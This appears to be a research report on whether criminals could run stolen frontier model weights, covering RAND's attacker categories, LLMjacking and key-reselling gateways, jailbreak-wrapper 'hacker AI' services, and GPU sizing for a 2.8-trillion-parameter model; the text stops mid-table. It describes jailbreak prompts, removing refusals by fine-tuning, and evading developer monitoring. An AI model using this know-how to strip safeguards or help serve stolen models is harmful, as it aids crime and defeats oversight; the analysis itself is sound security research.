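# Whether criminal groups could run stolen frontier AI models

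## What a thief of model weights would have, and what would still be missing

A large language model is a computer program that answers requests with text or code and increasingly carries out long tasks by operating other software. Frontier models are the strongest at any given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them at great expense. Each model's weights are stored in a set of very large files. The weights are numbers, about a trillion or more in a frontier model, that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model answers well. A thief who copied the files would have everything the model had learned, but would still need machines able to run it and people who know how.

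Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights secret and give customers access only through their own service or a licensed cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. These closed models are the ones worth stealing. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, and can monitor its own service for abuse and ban customers. A thief running the weights elsewhere avoids the monitoring and bans, and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

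*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, explains its focus on protecting weights by citing training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids these costs, as well as the work of gathering the data and finding the methods.

### Who could take the files

RAND sorted possible attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), each describing the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting training methods, reprinted the definitions unchanged.

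| Category | People | Time | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority attacks |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
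| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, a handful of times |

Major criminal groups therefore belong in the middle category, or the one below it when they attack whoever happens to be vulnerable. Groups in the middle category are still capable attackers. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights and, after consulting experts, judged that eight were feasible for states but not for the three lower categories. However, the scores assume that the victim has the defences of an average technology company, and a leading AI developer should be a harder target.

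OC3 also includes insiders, who have fewer resources but start with access. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, illustrated the danger in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). If 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure of each one, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, a little over a third. This isn't a forecast, because the 98% is invented and the calculation treats the employees as independent, but it explains why a criminal group might prefer bribery or extortion to a break-in.

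The ladder measures attackers' ability to break in and take the files. It does not estimate whether the ten professionals could then run the stolen model. Breaking into networks and keeping a very large model running require different skills, and the million dollars in the definition covers only the theft.

News searches found no report of criminals stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. Most of the coverage they returned dates from July to September 2026, so they could have missed a theft disclosed before July or between October and early December. They would also have missed any theft that has not been discovered. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, the intruders were inside their victims' networks for about 14 months before anyone caught them, according to the estimate Nevo cited.

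The known leaks of model weights were less serious. Someone published Meta's Llama online in 2023, but Meta was already giving the model to almost anyone who asked and meant to release it anyway. In 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French developer, anonymously uploaded a Mistral model that became known as Miqu. Mistral's chief executive half-jokingly suggested that the uploader might consider attribution. Nevo did not regard either case as the kind of theft the RAND report was about, which seems right because neither company was guarding the files closely.

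OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, described a more recent incident in which operators manipulated exchanges with the company's models to extract the hidden reasoning behind their answers. The operators took no weights. Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, can reproduce some of the original model's abilities without copying its files.

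### From files to a working model

Serving a model means keeping it loaded on hardware and answering requests. Software splits each request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens, according to RAND. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete, so a page of text takes hundreds of steps.

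A model uses its weights to generate each token, so they must be held in GPU memory, the fast memory attached to the graphics processors that do most of this work. A hard disk can store the files cheaply, but reading the weights from disk for every token would make the model extremely slow. A frontier-scale model is also too large for the memory of a single GPU, so operators spread it across a node (one server, usually with eight data-centre GPUs) or across several nodes that must exchange results at every step.

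Two techniques can reduce the computation or storage needed to run a model. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. This greatly reduces the computation per token but does little to reduce storage, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be ready. Quantisation reduces storage by recording each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the weights to a quarter of their size, sometimes with a loss of quality. Quantisation would therefore help a thief short of GPUs more than a mixture-of-experts design would.

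A program called an inference engine manages all this. Two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, are free. The engine loads the weights, divides the work among the GPUs and handles the queue of requests. It also needs a description of the model's architecture, the exact sequence of calculations that use the weights. Programmers have usually already added this description for popular open-weight models, but a thief might have to write it for a closed model with an unusual design.

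RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, though Nevo conceded that this does not always work fully. RAND also noted that the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, since it is small and many employees need to know it. An attacker may not need to infer it at all, because, as Banerjee observed in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, one who got far enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the developer's other technical secrets too. A group that stole the serving code along with the weights would have much less to reconstruct than one that bought only the weights from somebody else.

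### Is the rest "small potatoes"?

In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo argued that a thief could use stolen weights, since producing them costs hundreds of millions of dollars but using them usually costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the architecture and some understanding of machine learning, but Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with the cost of training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues went further, writing that possessing a frontier weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability".

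At half a cent per thousand tokens, a million words cost less than seven dollars. (RAND gives the price as about $0.0065 "per word", but evidently means per thousand words.) A long automated task that used ten million tokens would cost fifty dollars. If a criminal group could run a stolen model at that price, the cost would hardly matter.

The cost per token is the cost of the machines divided by the number of tokens they produce, so it is low when many users keep them busy. A group with stolen weights cannot buy seven dollars' worth of tokens from a frontier model, because nobody else is serving its copy. It must first obtain enough GPU memory for the whole model, and it pays for that memory whether it asks one question a day or a million. Nevo's figure shows that running a model is far cheaper than training one, but not the least a thief would have to spend to start.

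Another objection is that stolen weights are less useful to a thief who lacks the computing power to exploit them. Developers now get better answers partly through inference scaling, which means letting a model produce long stretches of intermediate reasoning, or many attempts, before it replies. This moves cost from training to use. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, concluded that if performance gains come at this stage, it matters less who has the weights and more who obtains the computing power. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) likewise concluded that rapid growth in computing at the point of use would make securing closed weights less important. The forum essay *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* applied the idea to terrorists, arguing that they would struggle to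 find the money or physical infrastructure to get much out of a stolen model.

These arguments hold only under certain conditions. GovAI expected the value of securing weights to fall only "somewhat". A group that wants a few difficult jobs done needs far less computing power than a company with millions of customers, even if each job now takes more of it. Inference scaling makes heavy use expensive, but for light use the harder constraint is still fitting the whole model into memory.

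Skill is another obstacle, though the evidence for this comes from ordinary cybercrime. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Bulletproof hosting providers* reports that very few cybercriminals can manage secure infrastructure on their own. Instead they rent it, often from bulletproof hosts, which are firms that knowingly ignore abuse complaints and takedown requests. One such host can support hundreds of criminals. A lack of skill therefore need not stop a group if somebody sells the missing service. The sample advertisement in the Australian guidance offers proxy networks, domain registration and servers for controlling malware, but it doesn't mention GPUs. Many of these hosts resell servers from legitimate companies that may not know who the final customer is, so they might be able to resell GPU servers in the same way.

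### Getting it, running it, wanting it

People disagree partly because they treat three questions as one: whether criminals can get the hardware, whether they can operate it, and whether they would want to. Nevo's cost figure is mainly evidence about the hardware. The Australian guidance is only indirect evidence about operation, since a web server is much simpler to maintain than a model spread over many GPUs. Neither shows that a group would want to run a stolen model, and a gang able to do so might still decide that another use of its money paid better.

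The answers also depend on who will use the model. A ransomware crew, which locks or steals a company's data and demands payment, might want a model for its own few operators. It would need only one working copy, could tolerate slow answers and occasional breakdowns, and would not have to reveal the copy to outsiders. But it would bear the whole cost of the hardware, including while the machines sit idle.

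A group selling access to hundreds of customers can spread that cost, but it has to advertise, take payments, keep spare capacity for busy periods, and employ staff to restore the service when it fails. Banerjee pointed out that a developer could train a secret trigger phrase into its model, then type the phrase into any suspicious service to check whether it was running that model. A group that keeps a stolen model to itself avoids this risk unless an outsider gets access.

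Banerjee also doubted that a thief could profit from offering a stolen model to the public, because the thief could not match the developer's GPU supply or economies of scale. If Russia, Banerjee's example, could not compete on price, a gang surely could not. An unreleased model might be an exception, but Banerjee expected the developer to respond by releasing it and undercutting the thief. The argument is brief, comes from a post that Banerjee described as hastily written, and depends on buyers wanting the lowest price. Criminal customers might pay extra for a model that refuses nothing and a seller who keeps no records that police could obtain.

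For private use, a group that can run a stolen model with a trillion weights can also run an open-weight model of similar size, which it can download for free. Banerjee noted that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, the stolen files add little. In response to a related worry, that stolen models soon go out of date, Nevo said it depends on what the thief wants. Someone who wants to do a specific terrible thing needs a model good enough to help with it, and does not care that a better one appears a few months later. A gang that wants money needs the stolen model to earn enough more than the free one to justify the cost and risk of the theft.

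## How criminals get the use of language models today

Criminals use language models mostly for routine work. They draft phishing emails, profile targets, debug malicious code, forge documents and sort through stolen data, according to *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey of the underground market by the American security company Rapid7. These tasks require a model and machines to run it, and criminal groups can get access to both in several ways.

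| Arrangement | Who made the model | Whose machines run it | Who pays for the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repackaged commercial chatbot | A company such as OpenAI | The developer's | The seller, out of customers' fees |
| Open-weight model behind a "hacker AI" brand | A developer that published the weights | The seller's, or those of a company that hosts open-weight models | The seller |
| Stolen access | Usually the developer of a closed model | The developer's, a cloud provider's or the victim's | The victim |
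| Local model | A developer that published the weights | The group's own, or servers it has broken into | The group, or the owner of the servers |

The categories overlap, since the seller of a repackaged chatbot may well run it on a stolen account. But a group with stolen weights would have to find its own machines to run them on, so how often criminals already do that matters most here.

### Fourteen services in 2023

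The first systematic evidence comes from *Malla* (short for "malicious LLM applications"), a 2024 Indiana University study by Lin, Liao and colleagues. They collected 13,353 listings posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. They filtered these by keyword, with GPT-4 and finally by hand, which left 25 listings for 14 services. The sellers promised malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites, at prices from a few dollars to $199 a month.

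The researchers then tried to obtain the products. They got two free samples and bought seven more. The seller of a service named DarkBERT grew suspicious of their questions and turned them away. The sellers of three others, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, took payment but never provided access.

Two of the nine samples, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were just jailbreak prompts, which are texts written to get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. The other seven each used a model, and the researchers tried several methods to identify it. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, which showed the model each program called. XXXGPT ran on Poe, a public platform for building chatbots, and its page there named the model. For BadGPT, the researchers monitored the network traffic.

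There were only clues to which models DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT ran on. DarkGPT's chat window listed its model as OpenAI's Davinci-003, EscapeGPT's traffic contained the name of another OpenAI model, and a download link in FreedomGPT's documentation led to an open-weight model. To check these clues, the team trained a classifier, a program that identified models by how they write. The team sent 20 requests for malicious code to each of six candidate models, six times at each of 21 randomness settings, and trained the classifier on the 15,114 answers it received. In tests, the classifier scored 0.87 on both precision (how often it was right when it named a model) and recall (how many of that model's answers it caught). Its results matched the clues in all three cases.

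Six of the seven services ran on OpenAI's models. BadGPT, XXXGPT and EscapeGPT used GPT-3.5, while Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and DarkGPT used the older Davinci models. The seventh, FreedomGPT, used Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, an open-weight variant of Meta's Llama 2.

The sellers of WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT sent each request to the Davinci models through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets one program use another company's model. All three services stopped working when OpenAI retired the two Davinci models on 4 January 2024. Lin and colleagues classed these models as "uncensored" because they answered without filtering, not because the sellers ran them.

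The researchers also found 198 free projects with similar purposes on Poe and a second public platform, FlowGPT. These projects used five models, four of which were commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The fifth, Pygmalion-13B, is an open-weight model with 13 billion weights. Two projects used it, and the platform offered it ready to run.

This evidence has two gaps. The team never saw inside five of the 14 services, including the most expensive, so one of those sellers could have been running its own model. The classifier could also choose only among its six candidates, so it would have assigned a stolen, unreleased model to whichever candidate produced the most similar text.

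Still, the sellers had little reason to go to such trouble. WormGPT took in $28,325 from 84 cryptocurrency payments in under two months, and the researchers and other buyers complained of receiving nothing. Buyers were paying largely for a product's name, and price had no clear connection to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and performed badly, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and did much better. When the researchers asked the nine products for programs to exploit two known software flaws, they got 50, of which 22 compiled and none worked on the real target.

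### Branded services in 2026

Models have improved greatly since then, but much of this retail market still works the same way. The clearest recent evidence comes from a study of one service's leaked source code by analysts at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg. *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026), an account of the study by the Russian trade publisher Открытые системы, reports that more than 4,000 people had registered with the service and about 200 had paid. Sellers in this market charge between $60 and $700 for what they describe as specialised AI without restrictions.

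The analysts found that the service used an open-weight model from the French developer Mistral. Its system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, told the model to act as an AI without limits. The service drew its answers from publicly available articles on cybersecurity. It lacked two of the advertised functions, automatic scanning of networks for open ports and the generation of polymorphic viruses, which change their own code to escape detection.

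The keywords of CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026), another Russian article on the study, include "Mistral-7B", the name of a model with about seven billion weights. A keyword is weak evidence for the size of the operator's model, but the size is plausible. A model that small fits on a good home graphics card. It is also roughly 140 times smaller than a model with a trillion weights, so running it would show very little about the operator's ability to run a frontier-scale model. The operator may not have run it at all, since several companies sell access to Mistral's open-weight models by the token.

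Xanthorox's seller made more ambitious claims, advertising it as a custom-built system with several model components, help with coding and a broad range of other uses. Google found that it ran on public models. That weakens what had looked like the best evidence, among products on sale, that criminals could build and run their own AI. Rapid7 also advised caution, saying Xanthorox was better understood as "an emerging or ambitiously marketed platform" than as a proven market leader.

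WormGPT has become something like a generic brand name. Its creator shut down the original in August 2023. Rapid7 reports that later versions share no code with it and are often simple interfaces to models such as xAI's Grok or Mistral's Mixtral, with a system prompt designed to get around refusals. Many of the smaller brands are similar interfaces or scams, though a few provide a model with fewer restrictions.

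We can't learn much about the most capable criminals from these products. A ransomware group with its own programmers is unlikely to spend $60 on a chatbot that recites security articles. The market for branded "hacker AI" serves beginners, who cannot easily tell a good product from a bad one. Its sellers have shown little skill beyond building a website, taking cryptocurrency and writing a system prompt. The evidence on stolen access gives some idea of what better-equipped groups may be doing instead.

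### Stolen access, step by step

The most capable models are closed, but a criminal can open an account with the developer like anybody else. Doing so costs money and leaves records. Criminals can avoid the cost and put someone else's name on the records through LLMjacking, which means using or reselling another person's or company's access to a model. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, says the practice emerged in May 2024, when researchers first reported intruders using stolen cloud accounts to reach language models. By early 2026 it had an organised market.

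The trade in access to language models starts with stolen credentials. Programs identify themselves to a model provider with an API key, a long password sent with every request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Developers sometimes accidentally leave these keys in code they publish. Thieves also use infostealers, malicious programs that copy keys and session tokens from an infected computer. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who has one may not need the password or the second login step.

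*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a batch of infostealer data that appeared in a Telegram channel in August 2026, where anyone who found the channel could have taken it. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Analysts at Okta, the login-security company where Kirk works, found that it contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for major technology and AI providers and dozens of valid API keys.

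Thieves and sellers then test the stolen keys with automated tools, because many are dead or open only weak models. The test requests are tiny, so the victim's bill barely rises until heavy use begins, according to *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of an investigation by Google. Even companies that don't use language models can be victims. In several of the incidents that Google investigated, the intruders turned on language models that the company had never activated on its cloud account.

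A single key is an unreliable product because it stops working when its owner or the provider cancels it. Intermediaries therefore pool many keys behind a gateway, a server that forwards each customer's request through a working account. The customer sees one address and one price. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, calls these gateways "LLM Mixers".

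The last step is resale. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reported that one gateway in the Google investigation offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and charged almost $1 million of model costs to a single victim. The seller would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much. A business that paid for its own computing could not survive on those terms. In one case, Google's investigators counted more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 17 per second.

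Some resellers also get access to models without a break-in, by using automated sign-ups to collect in bulk the free credits that cloud companies give new customers. Kirk described one seller of cheap access to Anthropic's Claude models that hoarded $100 credits from Amazon's cloud service. A configuration error by the seller's operators revealed that it had nearly 900 active users.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

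In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) of the company Pillar Security describe a single operation that covered the whole chain, from attacks on AI servers to the resale of access. A honeypot, a decoy that imitated badly protected AI servers, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers traced some of them to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers.

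The operators found targets through public services that catalogue exposed servers, and typically tested a newly listed target within two to eight hours. They then sold working access through a gateway, which they advertised on Discord and Telegram, and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. According to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, the marketplace's discount was 40 to 60%.

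The 35,000 sessions came from three groups of attackers, so the marketplace accounts for only part of them. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect models to a company's files and databases. Each session is also an attempt on a decoy, not a theft. Cohen and Fogel give an average of 972 attacks a day, which doesn't quite match their total, since 35,000 over 40 days is 875 a day.

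The operation's marketplace sat on bulletproof hosting in the Netherlands, but this doesn't show that such hosts already supply criminals with the means to run models. A gateway only forwards text, so it runs on an ordinary web server. The GPUs that run the models belong to a developer, a cloud provider or a careless company.

Some of those careless companies ran models themselves. The targets included servers running the inference engine vLLM and others running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. Their owners had obtained the hardware, loaded the weights and got everything working, but left the servers open to outsiders. An attacker who finds such a server gets a running model without having to obtain hardware or set up the model.

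### Prices, and who is buying

The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that sellers on dark-web markets were offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97% off. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, attributes the figure to Google's threat-intelligence researchers. The most expensive personal subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude cost $200 a month, so a 97% discount would reduce the price to $6. Some sellers also guaranteed free replacement credentials if the developer banned the account.

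Kirk found discounts of 70 to 90%, compared with 40 to 60% at Bizarre Bazaar's marketplace, but the sellers were offering different things. A single stolen login may stop working the next day, while a gateway that replaces disabled keys provides continuing access. The discounts are also based on asking prices in a market full of fraud. A buyer who pays for a frontier model at 97% off cannot easily tell whether the gateway is forwarding some of the questions to a cheap open-weight model instead.

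Some of the buyers are not otherwise criminals. The sellers' websites look professional, and Kirk thinks some customers may not realise at first that they are breaking the provider's terms. Kirk also thinks it very likely that people in China use these services to reach American models they cannot get directly. The size of the market therefore shows strong demand for cheap frontier models, but it doesn't measure how much crime people commit with them.

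Stolen access gives a criminal group the strongest released models, on professionally maintained hardware, for the price of a few meals. Morin observes that the buyer needs no technical skill. Running stolen weights would have to offer the group some advantage over buying this access.

Resold access has weaknesses. The developer's refusals, monitoring and bans still apply, and sellers offer "guaranteed access" because bans are common. A long automated job may fail halfway through if a key stops working. A group that processes a victim's stolen files through another group's gateway has to trust those criminals with the files. A group that cared about secrecy or reliability would have good reasons to run its own model.

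### Do criminals host models themselves?

Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, and others have claimed that criminals increasingly host their own models. This is plausible because open-weight models are free, outside their developers' control, and now useful. A study by Positive Technologies and ITMO found that they were between 5 and 13 months behind closed models on cybersecurity tasks. But "hosting a model" can mean anything from running a model with seven billion weights on a gaming computer to running one with a trillion weights on a rack of servers, and the quality of the evidence varies.

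Some claims of self-hosting are only advertising. Rapid7 found that services at the upper end of the market, where professional-grade offerings can cost thousands of dollars, claim to use self-hosted systems, which would reduce their dependence on mainstream platforms. Sellers have good reason to claim this, because self-hosting suggests privacy and permanence to customers who have lost accounts before. Customers cannot check the claim, and the bolder claim about Xanthorox was false.

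The cases where somebody examined how a product worked support a modest version of Flashpoint's claim. FreedomGPT in 2023 and the leaked service in 2026 both used open-weight models. But two services three years apart cannot establish a trend, and knowing which model each service used does not show whose machines ran it.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, makes the strongest claim. According to IT之家's account of the Financial Times interview, he said that some criminal and state-backed groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own AI models there, much as earlier intruders installed software to mine cryptocurrency. His claim deserves weight because he has 20 years in the field and sees incident reports that outsiders do not. If he is right, some attackers can already set up a model on unfamiliar hardware, which is more than any gateway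 operator has to do.

The account of the interview gives no number of cases, no names and no model sizes. It also puts criminals together with state-backed groups, although the two differ greatly in money and staff. An intruder who runs a small model on one hijacked server is doing what a keen hobbyist does at home. Whether a hijacked machine could hold a much larger model depends on its GPUs.

The search for this report found no documented case of a criminal group serving a frontier-scale model itself, and no confirmed size for any smaller model that a group served on its own machines. The search was far from complete and may have missed cases. The closest evidence of a size is the "Mistral-7B" keyword, but it is unclear who ran that model.

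Criminals have also used larger models, but in the documented cases these always ran on other people's hardware. FlowGPT supplied Pygmalion-13B. Rapid7 describes the WormGPT successors that used Mixtral as often simple wrappers around a model that someone else provided. If one of those sellers did host Mixtral, it was running a model with at most about 141 billion weights. According to Morin, LLMjackers were looking for accounts with access to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights, within days of its release, even though they could have downloaded it for free.

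In that last case, some criminals stole access to a large, capable model even though its weights had been published. This suggests that getting the weights was not the main obstacle to running it themselves. They presumably stole access because it was easier or cheaper, so the case does not prove that they were unable to run the model.

The sources are also more likely to miss some kinds of hosting than others. Lin and colleagues could study services because sellers advertised them. Pillar's decoy caught people who attack exposed servers, and a developer sees only what passes through its own systems. None of these sources would reveal a gang that downloaded a large open-weight model, rented hardware under a false name and kept the model to its own members. Outsiders might learn of it only if police seized the servers or a member leaked the group's files.

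A gang that sold access to a frontier-scale model on its own machines would be easier to find than one that used the model privately, because it would need customers, and researchers can pose as customers. They have done this since 2023, and the products they examined used commercial models or small open-weight ones. The lack of a known case is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals are not openly selling such access, but much weaker evidence about what a well-funded group does in private.

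## How much hardware a frontier-scale model needs

A gang that wanted to run a frontier-scale model for its own members would first have to find enough GPU memory to hold it. An assessor can estimate the number of GPUs without any inside knowledge:

GPUs needed = (parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory + overhead) ÷ memory per GPU

The parameters are the individual weights. Each takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Working memory stores intermediate results for every conversation in progress, so the GPUs don't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. It grows with the number and length of the conversations. Overhead covers the software's buffers and any weights duplicated across GPUs. The assessor then rounds the answer up to a number of GPUs that the engine can divide the model evenly across.

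Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is the best-documented model for this estimate. It has 2.8 trillion parameters. The largest Chinese models before it, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, had 1.6 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. K3 is also close enough to the frontier to be a fair stand-in for a stolen model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that it scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, while OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8.

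### From parameters to gigabytes

Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1,400 gigabytes (GB), but the published files take 1,560 GB. A breakdown by the chipmaker AMD (2026) explains the difference. The experts, which contain about 98% of the parameters, take 1,446 GB, or 4.25 bits per parameter, because each small block of 4-bit numbers comes with a shared scaling factor. The other 2% are stored at 16 bits each and take 114 GB.

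Running the model takes more memory than storing the files. In AMD's layout for eight GPUs, every GPU keeps its own copy of some smaller layers, which raises the total to about 1,640 GB. A conversation of a million tokens, the longest K3 can handle, adds about 124 GB across the eight GPUs. Most conversations are much shorter, and one of 50,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, adds less than 1 GB on each GPU. SGLang's figure per token is about twice as high, which would make sense if it stores the intermediate results at 16 bits and AMD stores them at 8.

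The total is about 1,760 GB with one conversation of maximum length. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set-up guide drafted before the weights came out, put the minimum at 1,680 GB, which is the simple 1.4 TB estimate plus a fifth. That is within 5% of the more detailed count, so an assessor who knows little else about a model can reasonably estimate the memory it needs as parameters times bytes per parameter, plus a fifth.

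### Why the unused experts still take up memory

K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, less than 4% of the total. In each of 92 layers, the routing component picks 16 of 896 experts for every token. The next token may need different experts, so the whole model has to stay in memory.

If the routing were random, 100 tokens (about 75 words) would use about 84% of the experts, and 250 tokens would use about 99%. Real routing is not random, and some experts may suit code better than poetry. But Moonshot's training method spreads the work among the experts, so a group could not expect a few experts to do nearly all of it. The group could keep some experts in a server's cheaper ordinary memory, but the model would slow down whenever it had to fetch them.

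Quantisation shrinks K3 less than it did older models, because K3's experts are already at 4 bits. A poster on Hugging Face, the website where developers share models, explained that a new 4-bit version of K3 would be about as large as the original. A group would have to go below 4 bits to save more, with a greater risk to quality.

### Which machines can hold Kimi K3

The H100 and H200 are older NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, and the B200 and B300 are newer. AMD's MI355X competes with the newer pair.

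| GPUs | Total GPU memory | Enough for Kimi K3? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | No |
| 16 H200s | 2,256 GB | Yes |
| 8 B200s | 1,440 GB | No |
| 16 B200s | 2,880 GB | Yes |
| 8 B300s | 2,100 GB | Yes, narrowly |
| 8 MI355Xs | About 2,470 GB | Yes |
| 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | No |
| 32 H100s | 2,560 GB | Yes |

Eight B200s have slightly too little memory. NVIDIA lists 1,440 GB for its eight-GPU machine, 121 GB less than the model's files alone require. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* therefore gives sixteen GPUs as the minimum for that generation.

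Eight B300s hold the model, though vLLM's developers say it can "barely fit". NVIDIA lists 2.1 TB of memory for the machine. Some users quote 2.3 TB, which comes from multiplying each GPU's 288 GB of physical memory by eight. With the lower figure and AMD's layout, each GPU would have about 57 GB left after loading the weights. The software needs some of that, but the rest would hold dozens of 50,000-token conversations. That would be plenty for a ransomware crew, even if the machine is barely adequate for a company with thousands of customers.

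The older H200 has 141 GB of memory, by NVIDIA's specification, so a group would need two eight-GPU nodes. vLLM's guide lists this arrangement as tested. The H100 has only 80 GB. Twenty-four H100s would have 1,920 GB, more than enough for the weights, but the engine cannot divide K3 evenly among them. The usual way of splitting the model requires a GPU count that divides both its 96 attention heads (parallel units that relate each token to earlier ones) and its internal width of 7,168. The largest such count is 32. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes how the company, which rents out GPUs, ran the model on 32 H100s in four nodes, although vLLM's guidance did not include the H100.

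The minimum is therefore one new machine, two slightly older ones or four older still. NVIDIA's B300 machine takes up ten units (about 44 centimetres) of a standard server rack and draws about 14 kilowatts. That is far more power than an ordinary household socket can supply, though only a small fraction of what a data centre uses.

### How fast it could run

Memory limits a model's speed as well as its size. To produce each token, the GPUs must read every weight that the token uses. For a single user, tokens per second therefore cannot exceed the memory bandwidth (the rate at which the GPUs read their memory) divided by the bytes read per token. Speculative decoding can exceed this limit because a small helper model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass.

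AMD's breakdown implies that K3 reads about 137 GB of weights per token. Only the chosen experts use 4-bit weights, and they account for just 26 GB. The layers that every token passes through add about 111 GB, mostly at 16 bits. NVIDIA (2025) gives a bandwidth of 64 TB per second in its datasheet for the eight-GPU B300 machine, so the ceiling is about 470 tokens per second. It is easy to overestimate this by assuming that all 104 billion parameters used for a token take half a byte each, which would give 52 GB per token and a ceiling of more than 1,200 tokens per second.

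AMD's layout lowers the ceiling further, to about 290 tokens per second, because each GPU reads its own copy of the duplicated layers. The GPUs also spend time exchanging results. vLLM's developers measured 111 tokens per second for one user on eight GPUs of the B300's generation, without speculative decoding. At that rate, writing ten million tokens would take about 25 hours. A long automated job would be slow but feasible, and much of its text would usually be input, which a model processes faster than it writes.

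Sixteen H200s have a combined bandwidth of about 77 TB per second, so their theoretical maximum speed is slightly higher, at about 560 tokens per second. They are unlikely to be faster in practice, because the two nodes have to exchange results over a network at every step.

Serving many users at once raises the total output. Suppose the model generates one token for each of 50 conversations at once, and each token uses a random set of experts. Together the tokens use about 59% of the experts, so the eight B300s read about 970 GB to produce all 50. Memory bandwidth then limits total output to about 3,300 tokens per second, seven times the single-user limit, but each user gets only 66 tokens per second.

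According to Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends far more than the minimum, 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) with fast links between them, because larger groups run the model more efficiently. With the experts spread over more chips, each chip has more memory left for conversations, and more users can share each reading of the weights. An assessor who took 64 as the requirement would overestimate the number of chips a small gang needs by a factor of eight. The figure is a better guide to what a criminal service with hundreds of customers would need to compete on price.

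### A newer model and a smaller one

Moonshot has since published the weights of a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026) gives the same parameter counts as for K3, so the improvement did not come from a larger model. It also reports that Moonshot changed some attention layers to make long conversations cheaper to run.

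The table compares both models with Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model that also uses 4-bit weights.

| | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
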